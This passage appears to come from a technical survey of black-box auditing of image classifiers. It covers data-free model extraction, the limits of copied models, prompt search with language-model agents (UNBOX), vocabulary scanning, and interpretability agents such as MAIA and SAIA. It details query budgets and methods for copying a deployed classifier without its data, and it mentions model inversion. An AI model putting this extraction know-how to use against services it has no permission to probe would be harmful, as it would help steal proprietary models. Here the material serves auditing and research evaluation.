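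Truong and colleagues copied a classifier without using any real images. They trained two networks against each other: a generator that makes images on which the copy and the original disagree as much as possible, and the copy, which learns to match the original's output on those images. Training the generator requires the original's gradient with respect to the image, which they approximated with the random-direction estimate. With one pattern per estimate, about 29% of the queries went to estimating gradients and the rest to training the copy. Using more patterns made the estimates more accurate but didn't save queries. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the method needed 10 million queries with one pattern and 20 million with ten.

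Subtracting the average log probability from each log probability gives a substitute for the raw scores. In three tested networks, this recovered the true scores almost exactly because the average raw score across classes was within 0.00002 of zero. The copy reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this correction and 73.2% with plain log probabilities. An auditor can't check from outside whether another classifier's average raw score is also near zero.

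*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) describes a newer method that uses only the original's top label. It trains two copies, and a generator that searches for images on which the copies disagree. When they disagree, at least one copy must be wrong about the original, so the image is worth a query. The generator gets its gradients from the copies, which requires no queries to the original.

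The table gives the main results and the time each would take at ten queries a second. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits.

| Experiment | Dataset | Output used | Queries | Time | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | SVHN | Probabilities | 2 million | 2.3 days | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 23 days | 95.5% | 88.1% |
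| Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac | SVHN | Labels | 2 million | 2.3 days | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac | CIFAR-10 | Labels | 10 million | 12 days | 95.6% | 85.2% |
| Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac | CIFAR-100 | Labels | 10 million | 12 days | 77.3% | 56.4% |
| Rerun of the 2020 method by Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac | CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 30 million | 35 days | 95.6% | 59.1% |

The rerun did much worse than the original, even with more queries. One possible reason is that Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac didn't rescale the classifier's inputs to match the generator's range, because they reasoned that an outsider wouldn't know the right range. Truong and colleagues had warned that accuracy can depend heavily on the settings, and their query counts exclude those used for tuning. The SVHN digits are also an easy case, since a copy trained on random noise alone reached 84% on them. Neither team tried ImageNet,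 which has larger images and 1,000 classes.

An auditor with no real images also has trouble knowing when to stop querying, because they can't test how accurate the copy is. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac show an earlier method whose copy had 51% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million, with large swings along the way. Accuracy swings less with their own method.

The latest claims involve far fewer queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) replaces the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, so that even the first queries contain recognizable shapes. It searches Stable Diffusion's codes for images on which the original is undecided between classes. After 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 52.1% of SVHN images using labels only and on 65.4% using probabilities. On CIFAR-100 with labels only, agreement rose from 20.0% after 2,000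 queries to 59.4% after 100,000.

These figures need independent confirmation, because the figures they are compared with are hard to believe. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 for the 2020 method after 100,000 queries, but Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million to reach 85% accuracy. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference in queries. Even if the figures are right, a copy that disagrees with the original on nearly half of the images is too unfaithful to support conclusions about it.

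The difference between the two measures matters for an audit. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac distinguish a thief, who wants a copy that gives the right answers, from someone preparing a further attack, who wants a copy that gives the original's answers, including the wrong ones. An auditor also needs a copy that reproduces the original's errors, because spurious cues show up largely in them. An original with 95.5% accuracy and a copy with 88.1% must disagree on at least 7.4% of the test images.

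An auditor who copies or searches a live service may also trigger its defences. Thesia and Suthar propose one that flags a series of queries if the images drift steadily in one direction, as they probably would in an XDream search. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac describe another, MisGUIDE, that returns misleading predictions to suspected copiers, so an auditor who triggered it would be explaining false outputs.

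### Why a perfect copy can have different features

Even if the copy matches the original on every image, it may have a neuron that responds to water when the original has none. In the earlier example, rescaling the weights changed a neuron's activation but not the output.

Mixing neurons together can also leave the output unchanged. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, the output is W2·W1·x, where x is the image and W1 and W2 are tables of weights. Replacing W1 with A·W1 and W2 with W2·A⁻¹, where A is any invertible table, gives the same output for every image because the two changes cancel, but each hidden neuron now computes a mixture of the old ones. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed networks of this kind and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar functions without similar internal representations,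 and vice versa. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise forced a network to use particular features. Robustness to noise in the weights did restrict which features it used, but an auditor cannot add noise to the original network's weights.

The same thing happens in ordinary training. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two small networks trained to recognize the same region, bounded by an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate, but their hidden neurons divided the plane along clearly different lines. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that networks that agree on a task need only preserve the information relevant to it. One network may therefore keep the colour of the sky in its activations while another discards it, with no effect on the predicted classes.

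A copy is therefore best used to produce guesses. The auditor can use its gradients to look for images or features that raise the snorkel probability, without querying the original, and then test them on the original. Some will fail, as the evolved images did when researchers moved them between networks. Chen and colleagues cite such failures as a reason to query the original directly. Training a copy takes millions of queries, so it is worthwhile only if the auditor has enough questions for the copy to save more queries than that.

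Model inversion is a related attack that recovers an approximation of the classifier's training data. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac mention it as one of the attacks that a copy of the classifier makes possible. That route first requires the queries to make the copy, which is 2 to 20 million for a small classifier on the figures above. A reconstructed training image might show a snorkel in the sea. The auditor would learn that the company's snorkel pictures probably included water, but would still have to query the classifier to find out whether water raises the snorkel probability.

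## Searching in words with a language model and an image generator

With an image generator that accepts text, an auditor can search over sentences instead of pixels or latent codes, so the result is already in words. Choosing the next description is hard because the auditor can't estimate a gradient by changing a phrase such as "a wooden chair" by a small numerical step and measuring whether the classifier's probability for "dog sled" rises.

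UNBOX, by Carnemolla and colleagues, leaves that choice to a language model. It calls the model once to criticize the text and again to rewrite it in response, as TextGrad does (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024). DEXTER, an earlier method from the UNBOX group (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues), also looks for prompts whose pictures strongly activate a class, but it needs the classifier's weights.

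### One step of the search

UNBOX works on one class at a time and repeats the following steps:

1. The generator G turns the current description p(t) into a picture, x(t) = G(p(t)).
2. The classifier returns the class probability s(t) for that picture.
3. The program calculates the trend, T(t) = s(t) − a(t−1), where a is a running average of the earlier scores. After each step it updates the average as a(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·a(t−1). The smoothing constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest score counts.
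4. The program calculates the intensity, I(t) = max(0, τ − s(t)), which is the distance by which the score falls short of a threshold τ of 0.01.
5. The trend becomes "up", "down" or "flat", and the intensity becomes "strong", "moderate" or "micro". The program looks up a ready-made sentence for each and joins the sentences into a message.
6. A language model with one set of instructions, the feedback agent, reads the description and the message and suggests changes.
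7. The same language model with other instructions, the updater agent, applies the changes and returns the next description, which may have at most 20 words.

Suppose the running average is 0.0010 and the new picture scores 0.0040. The trend is 0.0040 − 0.0010 = 0.0030, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.0001, so the program records "up". The intensity is 0.01 − 0.0040 = 0.0060. Carnemolla and colleagues don't give the cut-offs between "strong", "moderate" and "micro", but their sentence for a strong edit mentions a probability below 0.001, so 0.0040 probably counts as moderate. The feedback agent then reads that the probability has improved and the description is on the right track, but that it should still try a different subject or context.

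The feedback agent should try a new subject or setting after three steps without change, or when the score is very poor or getting worse. The updater agent must make exactly the suggested edits and keep the original subject unless the feedback names a new one.

Both agents work from text alone, so neither can detect when the generator leaves the sled out of "dogs pulling a sled". The search may then drop a good description because the image didn't match it.

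### What the program remembers

Carnemolla and colleagues found that the trend and intensity weren't enough. The search discarded promising details, overwrote useful changes, and could swing back and forth or get stuck, so they added a memory with three parts.

The program saves every description that scores at least 0.01. It then splits each saved description into words, drops words such as "a" and "with" that mean little on their own, and generates a picture from each remaining word alone. The classifier scores these pictures, and the program keeps the five words whose pictures get the highest class probability. The feedback agent receives the best descriptions and words, along with the last ten descriptions and the criticism of each. The result is the five words kept when the search ends.

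Carnemolla and colleagues explain the purpose of the word list with the class "dog sled", which huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing might all trigger. The list can include all of these, while a search that moves from one description to the next could settle on one and lose the others.

The limit of 1,000 steps applies only to the main loop, and the word tests need additional queries. A 20-word description may contain ten words worth testing, and each test takes one picture and one query.

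A single-word test can also miss a real cue. ImageNet has separate classes for the Siberian husky and the malamute, so the classifier will probably assign most of the probability for a picture of a husky alone to those classes and little to "dog sled", even if huskies raise the raw score for "dog sled". UNBOX ranks words by probability, but an auditor who receives the full list of probabilities can reduce this problem by ranking them by the substitute for the raw score described earlier.

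Each word's rank on the list also depends on a single picture. *CoSy* (2024), a method for checking the words that other methods assign to neurons, instead generates several pictures from a word and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The score is the share of all pairs, one generated picture and one control picture, in which the generated picture has the higher activation. A score of 0.5 means the word makes no difference, and 1 means every generated picture has a higher activation than every control. To test a word for a class, the auditor can use the class probability instead of an activation. If the auditor has no photographs, pictures generated from random words can serve as the controls.

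### An invented run for "dog sled"

The run below is an illustration with made-up scores and a smoothing constant of 0.5.

| Step | Description | Class probability | Average before | Trend | Size of next edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a picture of a random object | 0.00002 | none | start | micro |
| 2 | a red mug on a plain background | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | flat | strong |
| 3 | a wooden chair in a garden | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | flat | strong |
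| 4 | a wooden cart on a country road | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | up | strong |
| 5 | a horse pulling a wooden cart in the snow | 0.0040 | 0.0003 | up | moderate |
| 6 | a reindeer standing in the snow | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | down | moderate |
| 7 | dogs pulling a wooden sledge across snow | 0.42 | 0.0016 | up | micro |

The first three steps are guesses because the scores don't show which changes would help. The cart in step 4 happens to share something with a sled, and from there the language model draws largely on general knowledge, such as that animals pull carts. In step 6 it replaces the horse but leaves out the pulling, and the score falls. The record of recent steps still contains the horse and cart, so the feedback agent can bring back the pulling with a different animal.

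The score at step 7 passes 0.01, so the program tests "dogs", "pulling", "wooden", "sledge" and "snow" separately. Say "sledge" scores 0.30, "snow" 0.002, "dogs" 0.001, "pulling" 0.0005 and "wooden" 0.00001. If a later edit changes "dogs" to "huskies" and "huskies" alone scores 0.006, it replaces "wooden" on the list. The next nine descriptions are small variations that the classifier also labels "dog sled", and the search stops at step 16 with "sledge, huskies, snow, dogs, pulling". A real search would probably take longer to get past the first few rows.

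This run never tried people in winter clothing. UNBOX tests only words from descriptions that already scored well, and ten small variations on one successful idea are enough to end the search. Something missing from the final list may therefore still raise the class probability.

### Settings, and what the main text leaves out

Both agents use gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and FLUX.1-schnell generates the pictures. The search ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier predicts the target class for ten pictures in a row. Because the search is partly random, Carnemolla and colleagues ran it three times and averaged the results.

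The paper doesn't give the smoothing constant, α, which can affect the message the feedback agent receives. Suppose the average is 0.0010, one picture scores 0.0040 and the next scores 0.0030. With α = 0.3, the average rises to 0.0019 after the first picture, so the second counts as "up". With α = 0.9, it rises to 0.0037, and the second picture counts as "down". The paper includes only excerpts of the agents' instructions. It gives a limit of 1,000 steps but not how many a typical search took. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess these details or find them in the code.

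The published thresholds also limit what the search can detect. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.00009 is ninefold but smaller than the tolerance, so the agent's feedback reports no change. Early scores can easily be that low. Every score above 0.01 has an intensity of zero, so the agent gets the same request for the smallest edits at 0.02 as at 0.90, even though at 0.02 another class scores higher.

Comparing the logarithms of probabilities would make the signal equally sensitive to proportional changes throughout the range. For example, an auditor could count any rise of at least half as "up". *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) describes a gradient-free prompt search that uses the log of a ResNet-18 class probability, with a budget of 5,000 or 10,000 prompts.

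Another difficulty is that the generator makes a different picture from the same description each time, unless the auditor fixes the random noise it starts from. UNBOX scores one picture per description, so a description can seem like an improvement by chance. *ConceptMix++* (2025), which searches for better prompts for image generators, reports that a single change to a prompt can sharply lower the score, partly because of this randomness. Its program starts every new attempt from the best prompt so far and shows the language model the full history of prompts, scores and feedback. UNBOX edits the latest description even if it did worse than the one before, although the feedback agent can see the best ones. Averaging the scores of five pictures per description would reduce the random scatter by a factor of about 2.2 but take five times as many queries.

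Some cues have no convenient name. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the search can fail for "howler monkey" because many ImageNet pictures of that class contain dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changes in wording barely affected the probability, and the search went back and forth without settling.

### The ablation on ten classes

Carnemolla and colleagues tested which parts of UNBOX matter by switching some off. They scored the resulting words by comparing them with the class name, with keywords from captions of training images, and with validation images of the class, where higher scores are better.

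| Memory of best descriptions and words | Intensity signal | Match with class name | Match with training captions | Match with validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Off | On | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| On | On | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The intensity signal alone doubled the match with the training captions, but it did not improve the match with the class name and slightly lowered the match with the images. Adding the memory improved all three. The table has no row with the memory but not the intensity signal, so the memory's effect on its own is unknown. The intensity signal might be necessary for the memory to work, or it might add nothing once the memory is there.

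Another problem with the comparison is that the description of the experiment leaves out how the program chooses its final words when the memory is off. The full method takes them from the memory. Without it, the program may search just as well but choose its five words badly at the end. To test whether the memory helps the search itself, the experimenters could hide it from the feedback agent but still use the single-word tests to choose the final words.

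The experiment also used only ten classes. Carnemolla and colleagues describe the match with the class name as a similarity, but they also call it an accuracy, and values like 0.50 and 0.90 would fit the fraction of classes matched correctly. In that case, the memory raised the number of correct matches from five to nine. If each of the four classes that changed had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The effect may well be real, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

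The ten classes also seem to have been easy. In the main experiment on 30 classes, the full method's match with the class name was only 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for ViT-B/16, a classifier with a different design. Carnemolla and colleagues do not name the ten classes or the classifier they used for them.

### Does the feedback steer the search?

All three rows of the ablation use the trend, so the experiment doesn't test whether telling the language model "up" or "down" helps. The model might do equally well without the trend, by making 1,000 varied guesses and keeping the best.

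*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers studied loops that use written criticism to improve a language model's instructions, testing them on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs they deliberately put wrong answers into the feedback. If the criticism worked like a gradient, this should have made the results much worse, but they found no significant drop in any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out altogether did hurt results on the logic puzzles. The main tests had a good chance of detecting a large effect of wrong feedback, but could have missed a smaller one.

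In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues let the program accept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate set of questions. This check made a significant difference with five candidates per step but not with one, which suggests that the gain came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

These results may not carry over to pictures. Melcer and colleagues think the loops mostly improved general instructions, such as to reason step by step, which help regardless of the feedback on a particular question. General improvements in wording won't change a picture of a mug into one of a dog sled. *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports an earlier experiment with models that combine images and text, in which the search became more efficient when ChatGPT was told how well its latest prompt had done. But those searches scored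 each prompt on a few labelled images, which a data-free auditor does not have.

A simple test would be to run UNBOX with the trend messages shuffled at random, keep everything else the same, and compare the final words with those from an ordinary run. If they were equally good, their quality would come from the memory and the number of attempts rather than the trend messages.

It is also unclear whether UNBOX needs two agents. In *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the language model receives a score for how closely the last picture resembled a target, then returns its criticism and a new prompt in one reply. Melcer and colleagues compared a chain of separate criticism and rewriting calls with a single call and found a significant difference only on the logic puzzles, where the chain did better. Merging UNBOX's agents would halve the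 calls to the language model but wouldn't reduce the queries to the classifier.

UNBOX most needs to be compared with random guessing that also uses the scores, because such guessing can perform well. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew 160 short random strings, inserted each between a text and its label, and kept the one that gave a language model the best accuracy on 64 training examples. Across nine text-classification tasks, the chosen strings performed within 1% of those that a language model had proposed and refined.

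Random guessing works there because good strings are common. A random string had a better than 40% chance of beating one written by a person. Words that lead the image generator to draw something like a dog sled must be much rarer, but 1,000 random tries could still find one. If 20 words in a vocabulary of 20,000 raise the class probability above 0.01, then 1,000 random words have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

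Carnemolla and colleagues report a random-word baseline whose match with the class names is only 0.03. They present it as a lower bound, and apparently picked the words blindly rather than by class probability. The comparison therefore shows that UNBOX beats words chosen without the classifier, but leaves open whether the language model finds better words than trying random ones and keeping those with the highest class probability.

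### Scanning a fixed vocabulary

The auditor can also do without a language model and test every word on a list:

1. Choose a vocabulary of, say, 20,000 words.
2. Generate one picture from each word and store it.
3. Query the classifier with each picture and record the probabilities of all classes.
4. For each class, sort the words by class probability.
5. Generate new pictures from the top words and query again, to remove those that were high by luck.

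A scan uses the probabilities of all classes for each picture, so one picture of "snow" provides information about "dog sled", "snowplow", "ski" and every other class. UNBOX uses only one class's probability and has to start again for the next class. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, a scan uses 20,000 pictures in total. Separate UNBOX searches could take up to 1,000 pictures per class in the main loop, before any single-word tests. That is up to 1,000,000 pictures, 50 times as many as the scan.

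For one class, however, UNBOX needs at most 1,000 pictures in its main loop, while the scan still needs 20,000. The two methods need the same number of pictures at 20 classes if every UNBOX search runs to the limit, or at 100 classes if the searches stop after 200 steps on average.

The repeats in step 5 add ten new pictures for each of the top 20 words, or 200 per class. That is 200,000 for 1,000 classes, and fewer if classes share top words. The scan's total is then 220,000, still less than a quarter of the UNBOX limit. The auditor can also reuse the stored pictures to query a second classifier, or a new version of the same one, whereas UNBOX has to generate new pictures because its descriptions depend on the scores.

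The scan is a serious alternative to UNBOX because UNBOX's final output is also a list of single words, ranked by the same test that a scan applies to every word. If the vocabulary contains UNBOX's five words and both methods use the same picture for each word, the scan's top five must score at least as high as UNBOX's. The language model can then only reduce the number of queries, by choosing which words to test. Its longer descriptions may contain information about how words work together, but the final list doesn't include it.

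A higher-scoring word isn't always a better explanation. If one unrelated picture in 1,000 happens to score well for a class, a scan of 20,000 words will turn up about 20 of them by chance, which is why the repeat pictures matter. The highest-scoring words will often be names for the class itself, so the auditor has to look further down the list to learn what else the classifier responds to.

The choice of vocabulary limits what the scan can find. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) offers some evidence that single words are enough for classes. Its neuron-labelling method normally writes free-form descriptions of the images that activate a neuron most. When restricted to the 20,000 most common English words, the same list that CLIP-Dissect uses, the method labelled the class outputs of ResNet-50 about as accurately, but single words were noticeably too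 limited for neurons in the middle layers. The method used real images and activations, so the result supports using single words for classes but doesn't show that a scan of generated pictures would work.

Many common words, such as "however" and "Tuesday", don't name anything visible. The generator will still draw something for them, and the auditor can use those pictures as controls. *TextCAM* (2025) builds its word list another way, by asking GPT-4o for as many colours, textures, shapes, abstract concepts, animals, plants, landforms and manufactured objects as possible, including parts of objects. An auditor can build such a list without the internal features that the rest of the method needs. For a dataset of birds, *TextCAM* adds phrases about traits such as bill shape. An auditor of a medical or industrial classifier would need a similar specialist list and a generator that can draw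 what is on it.

Ambiguous words are a problem for any such list. An image generator prompted with "crane" may draw the bird or the machine, and with one picture per word the auditor sees only one of them. UNBOX's longer descriptions can make the meaning clear, but its single-word tests have the same weakness.

Combinations of words are harder to search than single words. A classifier may respond to dogs in front of a load on snow, but only weakly to dogs, loads or snow alone. The 20,000 words form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. A language model should have the advantage here because it can propose only combinations that make sense.

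Nobody appears to have published a scan of a whole dictionary against an image classifier. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest method, PromptAttack, which looks for kinds of picture that a classifier gets wrong by systematically testing combinations of properties. Experts list several properties, such as colour and background, with a few options for each. A template combines one option from each property with the class name to make a prompt. The program generates several pictures per prompt and ranks the prompts by the median class probability, because a few badly drawn pictures could distort the mean.

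Five properties with four options each give 4^5 = 1,024 possible prompts. Metzen and colleagues can reduce this number by choosing a subset in which every pair of options from different properties appears together at least once, which takes only 16 well-chosen prompts. The same pictures also show which wrong classes gain probability. Among pictures meant to show minivans, the researchers found one kind that ResNet-50 labelled "police van" unusually often, and another that a different classifier labelled "snowplow".

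PromptAttack needs the class name, since every prompt contains it, while a scan or an UNBOX search can start without it. An auditor can also combine the methods by scanning for words that raise a class probability on their own, testing the top words in pairs with a PromptAttack-style template, and giving the best pair to a language model as a much better starting point than "a picture of a random object".

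The published experiment could have compared UNBOX directly with a scan. Three runs on 30 classes could take up to 90,000 pictures in the main loop for each classifier, so a scan of 20,000 words would have added less than a quarter to that.

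## Testing hypotheses with a language-model agent

A search for high scores can find a description that works without showing which parts of it matter. In the invented UNBOX run, "dogs pulling a wooden sledge across snow" reached a class probability of 0.42, but the snow may have contributed nothing. The auditor could test this by replacing only the snow with grass and comparing the two probabilities.

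A language-model agent can run such experiments without supervision. The agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses the next step. It states a hypothesis, such as "the classifier relies on snow", makes pictures with and without snow, queries the classifier with them, and revises the hypothesis if the scores don't fit. Unlike the language model used by Carnemolla and colleagues, which tries to raise a score, the agent tries to answer a question, so it can learn as much from a low score as from a high one.

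### From word functions to vision networks

The first agents of this kind worked on text. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. Its Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA) could run each function on inputs it chose but couldn't see the code. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". An agent will miss the exception unless it tries a South American country such as Peru. Other functions score from 0 to 1 how closely a word fits a hidden subject, such as plants. This score is much like the output an auditor gets for one class.

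The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed local details. An agent with the same weakness might discover that water raises the snorkel probability but miss that swimming pools are an exception.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images with an agent called MAIA. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and can use tools to generate and edit images. The researchers used it mainly to describe neurons in three vision networks, 100 in each. To test a description, they had a second language model pick the prompts most and least likely to activate the neuron if the description were true, then measured the neuron's activations on the resulting images. MAIA's descriptions did better than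 those of MILAN, an older method that describes a fixed set of top-scoring images, and often did as well as those of human experts with the same tools.

The same experiments work on a class probability. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed a person to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few pictures. Its successor, SAIA, addresses this by testing its own conclusion before finishing.

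### SAIA's actions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent built to find which visual attributes a model relies on when it recognizes an object. SAIA runs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes short Python programs that combine the following actions.

| Action | What it does | Does the auditor need photographs? |
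|---|---|---|
| Query | Sends pictures to the classifier and returns a score for each | No |
| Generate | Turns text into pictures | No |
| Edit | Changes a picture according to an instruction such as "make it winter" | No, if the picture is a generated one |
| Retrieve | Scores a collection of photographs and returns the 15 highest | Yes |
| Summarize | Describes pictures, or what they have in common, in words | No |

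Retrieval is the only action that breaks the data-free constraint, and it takes far more queries than the rest of the method. Scoring the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set takes 83 minutes at ten queries a second, although one pass covers every class if the API returns all the probabilities. An auditor without photographs can switch retrieval off, but would also have to change the later self-reflection stage, which shows the agent ten top-scoring photographs. Li and colleagues report no run without photographs, so SAIA's data-free performance is unknown.

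SAIA also needs the class name, because the agent's instructions specify which object the classifier detects. The agent looks for features that raise or lower the score while that object is present.

Unlike UNBOX's agents, SAIA's agent can view the generated pictures and detect when one doesn't match its prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing half of the agent's prompts to the generator with empty ones, which produced unrelated pictures. In 80% of the corrupted trials, the agent detected the mismatch and either changed its approach or ignored the unrelated pictures.

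### The self-reflection stage

When the agent reaches a conclusion, the program tests it on new pictures. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 prompts include the target object. If the agent concludes that a teddy bear detector relies on educational settings, the first ten prompts describe teddy bears in classrooms and similar places, and the other ten describe them elsewhere.

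The image generator FLUX.1-dev draws the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two groups differ by more than a set threshold, the program returns the conclusion and stops. Otherwise the agent receives the pictures, prompts and scores, writes new hypotheses to explain the mismatch, and starts another round of experiments. In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with a bear scored highest, and classrooms without people scored only moderately, so the agent's next hypotheses were about contact with children.

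A conference poster by Li and colleagues shows two rounds of the agent's tests on a suit detector. In the first round, the agent tested black suits, and the three pictures shown scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. Three pictures from its test of corporate settings scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76. The agent concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings, although the 0.39 was already a reason to doubt this. In the self-reflection stage, the agent then found corporate pictures with low scores and other pictures with high ones.

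In the second round, the agent tried different camera angles and then compared men with women. It concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. This time the pictures that should score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those that should score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

Li and colleagues cap the process at ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. If no conclusion passes the threshold, the program returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so a typical run lasts 20 to 80 minutes. Testing conclusions on 20 pictures per round adds only 40 to 80 queries to those the agent makes in its own experiments during such a run.

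### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues compare SAIA with other methods using a predictiveness score, the share of new images whose scores a description correctly predicts as high or low. As in self-reflection, a language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. A cut-off divides the classifier's actual scores into high and low. If eight of the first ten images score high and nine of the other ten score low, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 0.85. A description unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would get about 0.5.

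The cut-off can hide a real effect. Suppose removing water lowers the snorkel probability from 0.95 to 0.70 in every picture, and the cut-off is 0.5. All 20 pictures then count as high, so the correct description "relies on water" gets only 0.5. An auditor should therefore also check the difference between the average scores, as SAIA does when deciding whether to stop.

Even a true description may score below 1, because the image generator doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for. Li and colleagues also score the true description and treat that score as the upper limit for every method.

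### 130 classifiers with a planted reliance

Nobody knows every cue that a classifier like ResNet-50 uses, so nobody can check an agent's answer against a complete list. Li and colleagues therefore built 130 models, each designed to rely on a cue they had chosen. Each model combines an object detector, Grounding DINO, with a second network that checks for an attribute. For example, a "bird" model might give its full score only to birds on a beach.

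The models rely on 18 kinds of feature: five colours, two materials, six settings, four demographic attributes (female, male, young and old), and the state of an object, such as an open umbrella. Some demographic models follow stereotypes, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores for men. Others reverse them, such as one that gives higher scores for women, to test whether the agent can find an unexpected reliance.

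A number, α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a model relies on its attribute, but the published descriptions of α contradict each other. According to the main text, the model multiplies the detector's score by α when the attribute is missing, and a higher α means stronger reliance. These statements conflict because multiplying by a high α, such as 0.9, barely changes the score. The appendix labels α = 1 "no discount", which fits multiplication by α, but it also reports that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5, which is inconsistent with multiplication by α.

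The poster gives a formula that fits the experiments. If O is the detector's score for the object, the model returns:

- O, if the object and the attribute are both present
- (1 − α) × O, if the object is present without the attribute
- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if the object is absent

With a detector score of 0.8, a bird away from the beach scores 0.08 at α = 0.9 and 0.40 at α = 0.5. The α = 0.9 setting is extreme because a bird away from the beach scores no higher than a picture with no bird, which makes the model practically a detector of birds on beaches. Most spurious cues an auditor might look for are probably weaker, so the results at α = 0.5 are more relevant.

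The planted models are also simpler than a softmax classifier in that they return a single detection score, which can't rise just because a rival class's score falls. An agent testing the class "snorkel" through an API would have to account for such rises too, for instance by using the substitute for the raw score.

### How much does self-reflection help?

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: a method like MILAN that only describes top-scoring images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-reflection, and the explanation with the highest predictiveness score from ten independent MAIA-style agents. SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over the rounds at both settings of α, approaching that of the true descriptions and ending well above all three alternatives. At α = 0.5, scores were lower, fluctuated in the early rounds and took longer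 to level off.

The comparison with ten independent agents is the most informative because SAIA gets up to ten attempts at an explanation, which could by itself account for its better results. The ten agents also get ten attempts but did worse, so the feedback from failed predictions seems to help.

The comparison may still favour SAIA somewhat, because the predictiveness score closely resembles SAIA's own stopping test. Li and colleagues also used a more independent measure, in which GPT-4 judged whether SAIA's answer or a competitor's was closer in meaning to the true description of a planted reliance. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's answer 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. Its preference was weaker at α = 0.5.

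SAIA's advantage is modest, since a rate of 50% would mean no difference. If GPT-4 chose at random whenever two answers were equally good, a rate of 60% could mean that SAIA was better on 20% of the models and equal on the rest. Many of the planted reliances may have been easy enough for every method to find.

### When a classifier relies on two attributes

Ten more models rely on two attributes each. Five give a full score only when both are present, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five give a full score when either is present, so a bench detector of this kind would give one to both a wooden bench in a street and a metal bench on a beach.

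| Models | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required (AND) | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both attributes required (AND) | MAIA-style | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | MAIA-style | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each row covers only five models, so SAIA's 80% and 20% are four models and one. The logic of the experiments nevertheless gives good reason to expect a difference. With a detector score of 0.8 and α = 0.9, the bench detectors would return roughly these scores:

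| Bench in the picture | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, in a street | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a street | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Suppose the agent has found only "beach" in the AND model. The test pictures of benches on beaches will include some metal ones, which score low, and the agent can tell from this mismatch that it has missed something. If half of the ten beach benches are metal, the predictiveness score is 15/20, or 0.75.

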